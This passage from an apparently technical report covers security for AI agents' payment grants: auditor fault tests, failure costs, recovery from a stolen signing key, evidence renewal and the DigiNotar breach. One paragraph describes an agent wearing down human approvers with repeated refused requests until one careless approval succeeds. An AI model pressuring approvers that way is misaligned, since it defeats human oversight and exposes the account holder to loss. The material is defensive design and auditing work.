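- For large amounts, a second person uses a different device with separate software, which decodes the same bytes independently.
- A signing device refuses any request that it can't display in full.
- Fixed rules apply whatever people approve. The route for routine payments, for example, can't change who the approvers are or replace any software.

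The last measure is probably the most valuable, because it works even if nobody notices a problem. A rule that allowed only ordinary transfers would have blocked the Bybit transaction even though it had all the required signatures.

The other measures work only if people read what they approve, and an agent can wear them down with requests. PunkGo discourages this by deducting units from an agent's budget for each refused request. In Zhang's test, the deduction was 3 units from a budget of 1,000. At that rate, an agent could still send a person about 330 bad requests before its budget ran out, and it would need only one careless approval to succeed. Limiting the agent to a few unanswered requests at a time, and making it wait after several refusals in a row, would protect Alice better.

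## Testing the whole base and recovering when one part fails

The installed system can fail because of a wrong setting or an unlisted dependency, even if every component passes its own tests. An auditor therefore has to break parts of the system on purpose and watch what happens. The operator also needs a plan for when a part breaks without warning.

### Six tests for an auditor

The auditor should work on a copy of the production system, with the same software and settings but separate keys. Each test needs, as a control, a valid request that succeeds before the fault and again after the repair, because otherwise a system that refuses everything would pass.

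The auditor also needs to check the reason for a refusal. Nelson's draft defines codes such as `RECEIPT_REVOKED` and `RECEIPT_EXPIRED`. If a test of revocation ends in `RECEIPT_EXPIRED`, it doesn't show whether revocation works.

| Fault | What the auditor does | Pass |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile inputs | sends the same raw bytes to two verifiers | both give the expected verdict on every message |
| Shifted clock | waits a day after agent B pays a refund, sets B's clock back to the time of payment, and resends the message | B refuses, and someone gets an alert |
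| Unreachable timestamp authority | silently drops all traffic to the authority and requests a new grant | the agent does not act on the grant, even if an administrator approves, and work resumes when the traffic does |
| Withdrawn key | withdraws a public key, then sends every verifier a new message signed with it | every verifier refuses within the operator's stated time limit |
| Log cut short | deletes the last three records from a copy of the log and rebuilds the tree | the verifier reports missing records if it holds an outside checkpoint that covers them, and "unknown" if it holds none |
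| Algorithm switched off | ends Ed25519 at a set log position, then submits an old record, a new one, and a new one with an old date | the verifier accepts only the old record |

When two verifiers agree, they read these inputs the same way, but they may share a mistake. In Ghosh's first run, both verifiers accepted the false claims about the address 87.0.0.1 described earlier, because the specification they followed was wrong. The expected verdicts must therefore come from what actually happened.

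It also matters who wrote the verifiers. Schrock's individual Internet-Draft, *Long-Term, Crypto-Agile Preservation of Authorization Evidence (EP-EVIDENCE-RECORD)* (2026), describes three verifiers written in different programming languages. They share one repository, and Schrock calls them a consistency check, not independent implementations. Only the JavaScript version checks witness signatures and outside timestamps, so an auditor cannot use agreement among the three to confirm that those checks work correctly.

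PCM's replay rules would fail the clock test unless the operator made the change to the floor described earlier. Passing the test shows that the software handles a sudden clock jump. The auditor should also set B's clock and the signing service's clock back ten minutes together, to test for an error they share.

Dropping traffic to the timestamp authority is a harder test than refusing the connection, because badly written software may wait forever for a reply. This test doesn't show what happens when the authority returns the wrong time.

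The operator needs a time limit for testing the withdrawal of a key. Nelson recommends that news of a revoked grant reach all active verifiers within 60 seconds, and the same target would suit a key. The auditor should also test a withdrawal while an action is under way. Nelson lets a harmless read finish but requires the software to abort anything destructive. A payment instruction can't be recalled once it has been sent, so a more realistic condition for passing is that the service marks the outcome as unknown. The test measures how quickly a withdrawal takes effect and doesn't show how soon anyone would discover that a key had been stolen.

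The shortened log tests only for deletion. A verifier that passes would still miss a record that the service never wrote.

Farley's minimum test set doesn't cover an algorithm that has been switched off. Only one of its six cases, a tampered Merkle proof, must fail, so a verifier that accepted every signature could still do well. Another case, a chain that moves from Ed25519 to ML-DSA-65, must verify. An operator who has stopped accepting Ed25519 needs extra cases from before and after the cut-off. Testing the switch can't show that the new algorithm is secure, but it does show how long the switch takes, which operators need to know after the findings of December 2026.

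Brömme suggests that a monitoring program regularly recheck stored records against their published digests, and that the operator also publish digests of its reports. Doing the same for the results of these tests would prevent anyone from later altering a failed result unnoticed.

### What each failure costs

Replacing the keys doesn't repair every failure. If a bug in the signing service's parser makes it read a refusal as an approval, the false record will have a genuine signature, proof and timestamp. The operator has to repair the earliest faulty component and then recheck everything that depended on it.

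| Component | What an attacker gains | Would anyone notice? | How far back the damage reaches | What restores trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serialisation | one signature that passes for two different objects | only by running another verifier on the original messages | to the first message the faulty program handled | a corrected rule, and a new check of every stored message |
| Hash function | two records with one digest | probably not until researchers publish an attack | to the earliest date when someone could have found collisions | a new function, and new digests for the archive |
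| Signature scheme | forged grants and records with any date | only if someone finds that the log lacks them | to every record without outside proof of its age | a new algorithm, and timestamps from before the break |
| Clock | expired grants and old messages that work again | yes, if someone compares it with independent clocks | to the last comparison that matched | a correct clock, and a review of decisions since then |
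| Timestamp authority | back-dated records with valid timestamps | only if a second authority dated the same records | to every timestamp under the authority's key | a second authority's timestamps on the same records |
| Private key | forged grants and records with any date | from unusual volume, or forgeries missing from the log | to the last outside checkpoint before the theft, or to the key's first use if there is none | a new key, and a cut-off for the old one |
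| Verifier's list of trusted keys | acceptance of the attacker's own signatures | yes, if another machine logs changes to the list | to the last copy that someone confirmed | the correct list, and a new check of everything accepted since |
| Signing service | genuine signatures on false records | only by comparison with outside statements | to the last time someone confirmed which program was running | a rebuilt service with new keys, and the same comparison for past records |
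| Executor | false results that count as independent | only by comparison with the service that did the work | to the last comparison that matched | a rebuilt executor, and repeated tests |
| Log | deleted records, or different histories for different readers | when readers compare checkpoints | to the latest checkpoint that outsiders hold | outside copies of the missing records |

### A key stolen at 13:20

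Suppose a signing service writes 1,000 records an hour, and an independent witness countersigns a checkpoint every hour. At 13:20 a thief copies the service's private key. The operator discovers the theft at 17:45 but doesn't yet know whether the thief could also write to the log.

The 13:00 checkpoint carries the witness's own signature, which the thief can't forge. Every record under it existed before the theft, so the thief made none of them with the stolen key. The later records need more work:

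| Record | What the evidence shows | What the operator should do |
|---|---|---|
| Under the 13:00 checkpoint | it existed before the theft | keep it |
| First covered at 14:00 | it existed by 14:00, which could be before or after the theft | confirm it with the approver or the payment company |
| First covered at 15:00, 16:00 or 17:00 | it entered the log after the theft | confirm it in the same way |
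| Logged after 17:00 | nothing about its age | get a witnessed checkpoint now, then confirm it |
| Valid signature, but not in the log | only that someone had the key | reject it |

A genuine record from 13:10 is in doubt because the thief could have written one at 13:40 and dated it 13:10. About 4,750 records need checking. Witnessed checkpoints every ten seconds would have moved the cut-off to 13:20 and cleared about 330 records. Discovering the theft an hour sooner would have reduced the number to check by 1,000, so better alerts would help more than extra checkpoints.

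If the operator cannot establish that the theft happened at 13:20, the cut-off should be the latest witnessed checkpoint before the earliest possible time of the theft.

Without an outside checkpoint, the thief can date a forgery to any day, so every record the key ever signed is in doubt. For a key used for 60 days, that is about 1.4 million records. Farley recommends publishing the period in which each key is valid, but this doesn't help here because the thief can choose a date within that period. The operator may trust its own backups, but an outsider has no reason to. A dishonest operator could use the theft as an excuse to disown an embarrassing record. The 13:00 checkpoint prevents this for the records it covers.

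A receiver can protect itself during those four hours by requiring an inclusion proof for the grant itself. Suppose the thief signs a $12,000 grant on a laptop at 14:30. If agent B checks only the signature, it accepts the grant. If B also requires proof that the grant is in the witnessed log, it rejects the grant from a thief who has only the key. A thief who can also write to the log can still succeed, but leaves an entry that investigators will find.

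The thief could also build a false log and ask the witness to countersign its checkpoint. If the witness did so at 13:40, it would have to refuse the honest checkpoint at 14:00. If a refusal sets off an alert, the operator would then learn of the theft nearly four hours earlier.

Ghosh's reference software logs every message and grant it signs, so an investigator can look up a suspect grant. But PCM receivers act on a grant without asking for proof that it was logged. Requiring this proof would delay new grants until the next witnessed checkpoint, which takes half an hour on average in this example. To avoid that delay, witnesses would have to sign checkpoints every few seconds, or B could require the proof only for large payments.

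Ghosh says that a receiver that learns of the theft should remove the key and treat everything it has accepted since the leak as unverified. Honest senders then have to repeat their requests. The operator should store the 13:00 cut-off with the archived public key.

Nelson's draft handles this case badly because actions taken under a grant remain valid if they happened before its revocation entered the log. If the revocation enters the log at 17:50, every payment the thief obtained from 13:20 until then counts as authorised. A revocation after a theft should therefore record both when it takes effect and when the theft may have happened. Certificate revocation lists have an optional field for the time of the theft, called the invalidity date.

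### Keeping old records believable

Records often have to outlast the algorithms that protect them. Schrock cites rules that require companies to keep some records for five or six years. The IETF standard RFC 4998, *Evidence Record Syntax (ERS)* (Gondrom, Brandner and Pordesch, 2007), mentions archives that must last 30 years or more.

Suppose Alice signs an approval with Ed25519 in 2026, and someone learns to forge Ed25519 signatures in 2029. An auditor who finds the approval in 2031 can't tell from the signature whether it is genuine or a forgery from 2030. But if a timestamp from 2028, signed with SLH-DSA, covers the approval and its signature, it shows that both existed before anyone could forge them. A timestamp from 2030 wouldn't help, because a forger could have made the approval by then.

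Gondrom and colleagues describe two kinds of renewal:

- Timestamp renewal puts a new timestamp over the old one. It is enough when the old timestamp's signature algorithm is about to weaken or its certificate is about to expire, and nobody has to open the archived records.
- Hash-tree renewal is necessary when the hash function that links the records is about to weaken. The software reads every record again, hashes it with a new function together with its old timestamps, and gets a timestamp on the new root.

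In a hash-tree renewal, finding all the original records may take much longer than hashing them. One computer can hash ten million records of about a kilobyte each, or 10 gigabytes, in minutes. Nobody can rehash data that the operator has erased.

Schrock applies the idea to signed approvals from agents' human supervisors. The first timestamp covers the approval's SHA-256 digest, and each later one covers the whole previous timestamp, possibly with a stronger hash function such as SHA-384. This protects against forged signatures if each timestamp is renewed early enough. It also protects against new SHA-256 collisions, because an attacker would have needed both versions of the approval before the first timestamp.

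It would not protect against second preimages, though. The later timestamps never cover the approval itself, so a substitute with the same SHA-256 digest would pass. Nobody is close to such an attack, but hashing the approval again with SHA-384 at each renewal would remove the risk with little extra computation.

Schrock acknowledges that a chain of renewals can't prove that the renewals were made in time. A verifier has to compare their dates with the date of the break, which outsiders may not know if the discoverers keep the break secret. It therefore makes sense to renew well before there is public evidence of a problem.

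The new timestamp also needs a stronger algorithm than the old one. Schrock's software for checking standard RFC 3161 timestamps accepts only RSA and ECDSA signatures, and the draft requires witnesses to use Ed25519. Operators should now plan to replace all three. Schrock also recommends using several timestamp authorities over the years, so that one dishonest authority can't undermine the whole chain.

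### One cloud account behind three components

An operator may run a time server, a key service and a log on separate machines and still depend on one cloud account for all three. Someone who takes over that account can set the clock back, sign a false record, and rebuild the log to include it, so that the date, the signature and the log all match.

Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance each year of taking over any one component, and needs all three to back-date a record unnoticed. If the components are independent, the chance of taking over all three is 0.01³, or one in a million. If a single account with the same 1% risk controls all three, the chance is 1%, which is 10,000 times as high. Adding a second log under the same account wouldn't change that.

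To find such dependences, an auditor can list each component's administrators, login system, cloud account, network, software libraries and update supplier. Anything listed for more than one component is a shared dependence and deserves attention. For example, two verifiers may import the same parser.

Some sharing is unavoidable in a small company. The cheapest improvement is usually to have another organisation keep the checkpoints, under logins that the operator's administrators can't reset.

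### DigiNotar, 2011

DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, kept its eight certificate servers in a physically secure room and its private keys in an HSM. But Prins (2011), in *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach*, found that all the servers belonged to one Windows domain, so one username and a weak password gave the attacker access to them all.

Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues (2012), in *Black Tulip*, the final report of the security company Fox-IT, reconstructed the attack:

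| Date in 2011 | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 June | the attacker breaks into DigiNotar's public web servers |
| 1 July | the attacker reaches the network with the certificate servers |
| 10 July | the first false certificate is ready |
| 19 July | DigiNotar discovers the breach and starts revoking false certificates |
| 28 August | someone publishes a false certificate for Google that DigiNotar had not revoked |
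| 30 August | DigiNotar asks Fox-IT to investigate |

In July, DigiNotar revoked 332 certificates in three rounds and believed it had contained the attack. But its records were missing the serial number of the Google certificate. Attackers used that certificate to intercept traffic from about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran.

The certificate servers kept their own logs, and the attacker, who had full control of those servers, had deleted or altered database records. Hoogstraaten and colleagues therefore concluded that the absence of suspicious entries proved nothing. They identified 531 false certificates and said the list was incomplete.

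The HSM didn't prevent any of this. It signed only when staff had activated a key with a smartcard, but DigiNotar had no records of when they had done so. Some servers signed revocation lists automatically, so their keys were active and available to the attacker. Only one smartcard, for retail payment certificates, had reportedly stayed in a vault throughout. An operator who uses an HSM should record every key activation in a log on another machine and deactivate keys that are not in use.

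The normal certificate check also failed, because DigiNotar's status service returned "good" for any serial number it had not revoked, including numbers it had no record of. On 1 September it began to return "revoked" for unknown numbers. A service that confirms agents' grants should, from the start, return "valid" only for grants it has on record.

Even that might not have been enough, because the attacker may have been able to issue certificates with the same serial numbers and dates as genuine ones. A status service for grants can avoid this by looking up the digest of the whole grant instead of a serial number. DigiNotar could no longer tell genuine certificates from false ones, so all certificates from the affected authorities had to be withdrawn, and software makers had to stop trusting those authorities. The attack led to the company's bankruptcy, according to *Operation Black Tulip*,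 a paper by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

### The order of recovery

After a suspected key theft, the order of the steps matters:

1. Make verifiers refuse the key for new actions. Don't wait for proof of the theft, because restoring a key that turns out to be safe is easy.
2. Stop the signing service. Copy its disks, memory and log, and have a witness countersign the log's current state, so that nobody can change it during the investigation.
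3. Tell everyone who relies on the key. DigiNotar discovered its breach 40 days before the Google certificate became public, and ENISA criticised it for not immediately informing customers and the authorities.
4. Establish the earliest possible time of the theft, and choose the last outside checkpoint before it as the cut-off.
5. Find out how the thief got in, then rebuild the service on a clean machine from reviewed code. A new key on the old machine could be stolen the same way.
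6. Log the revocations, then create the new key. Send its public key to verifiers through the offline root key or by hand, never in a message that only the stolen key has signed.
7. Ask people to approve their grants again. Automatically signing the old grants with the new key could turn a forgery into a genuine grant.
8. Compare all records after the cut-off with outside statements. Mark each one as confirmed, false or unresolved, and don't delete any.
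9. Repeat the six tests, then restart the agents, beginning with those that can do the least harm.

The first three steps should take minutes, so the operator should rehearse them. A rehearsal will also reveal practical problems, such as a contact list stored on the machine that has to be shut down.

### When to fail closed

Refusing to act when a check is impossible protects the guarantees, but it also stops legitimate work. For a shop, stopping is clearly the better choice. If agents handle 100 refunds an hour at $50 each, a four-hour stop delays $20,000 in refunds, and staff can pay the urgent ones by hand, whereas a thief with a stolen key could keep requesting refunds from running agents until someone notices. For an agent that passes on alarms in a hospital, stopping could be more dangerous than acting on an unverified message.

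Nelson's draft requires agents to stop if the log is unavailable or the software can't confirm that a grant is still valid. Every refusal comes with a safe alternative called `NO_OP_WITH_LOG`, which does nothing except record the refusal. If the log is down, the software must store that record elsewhere until the log returns.

An operator who can't tolerate a complete stop can define a small emergency allowance in advance. For example, B might pay refunds of up to $50 each without a fresh timestamp, up to a total of $1,000 per outage. The total has to be an amount the operator is willing to lose, because an attacker could cause an outage in order to use the allowance. B has to count the payments itself, and someone should check each one afterwards.

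This kind of allowance suits an outage, when the keys are still safe and only some evidence is missing. After a key theft, B can't tell the thief's requests from legitimate ones, so any emergency work needs a separate key that the operator has kept offline, or a person who confirms each request by phone.
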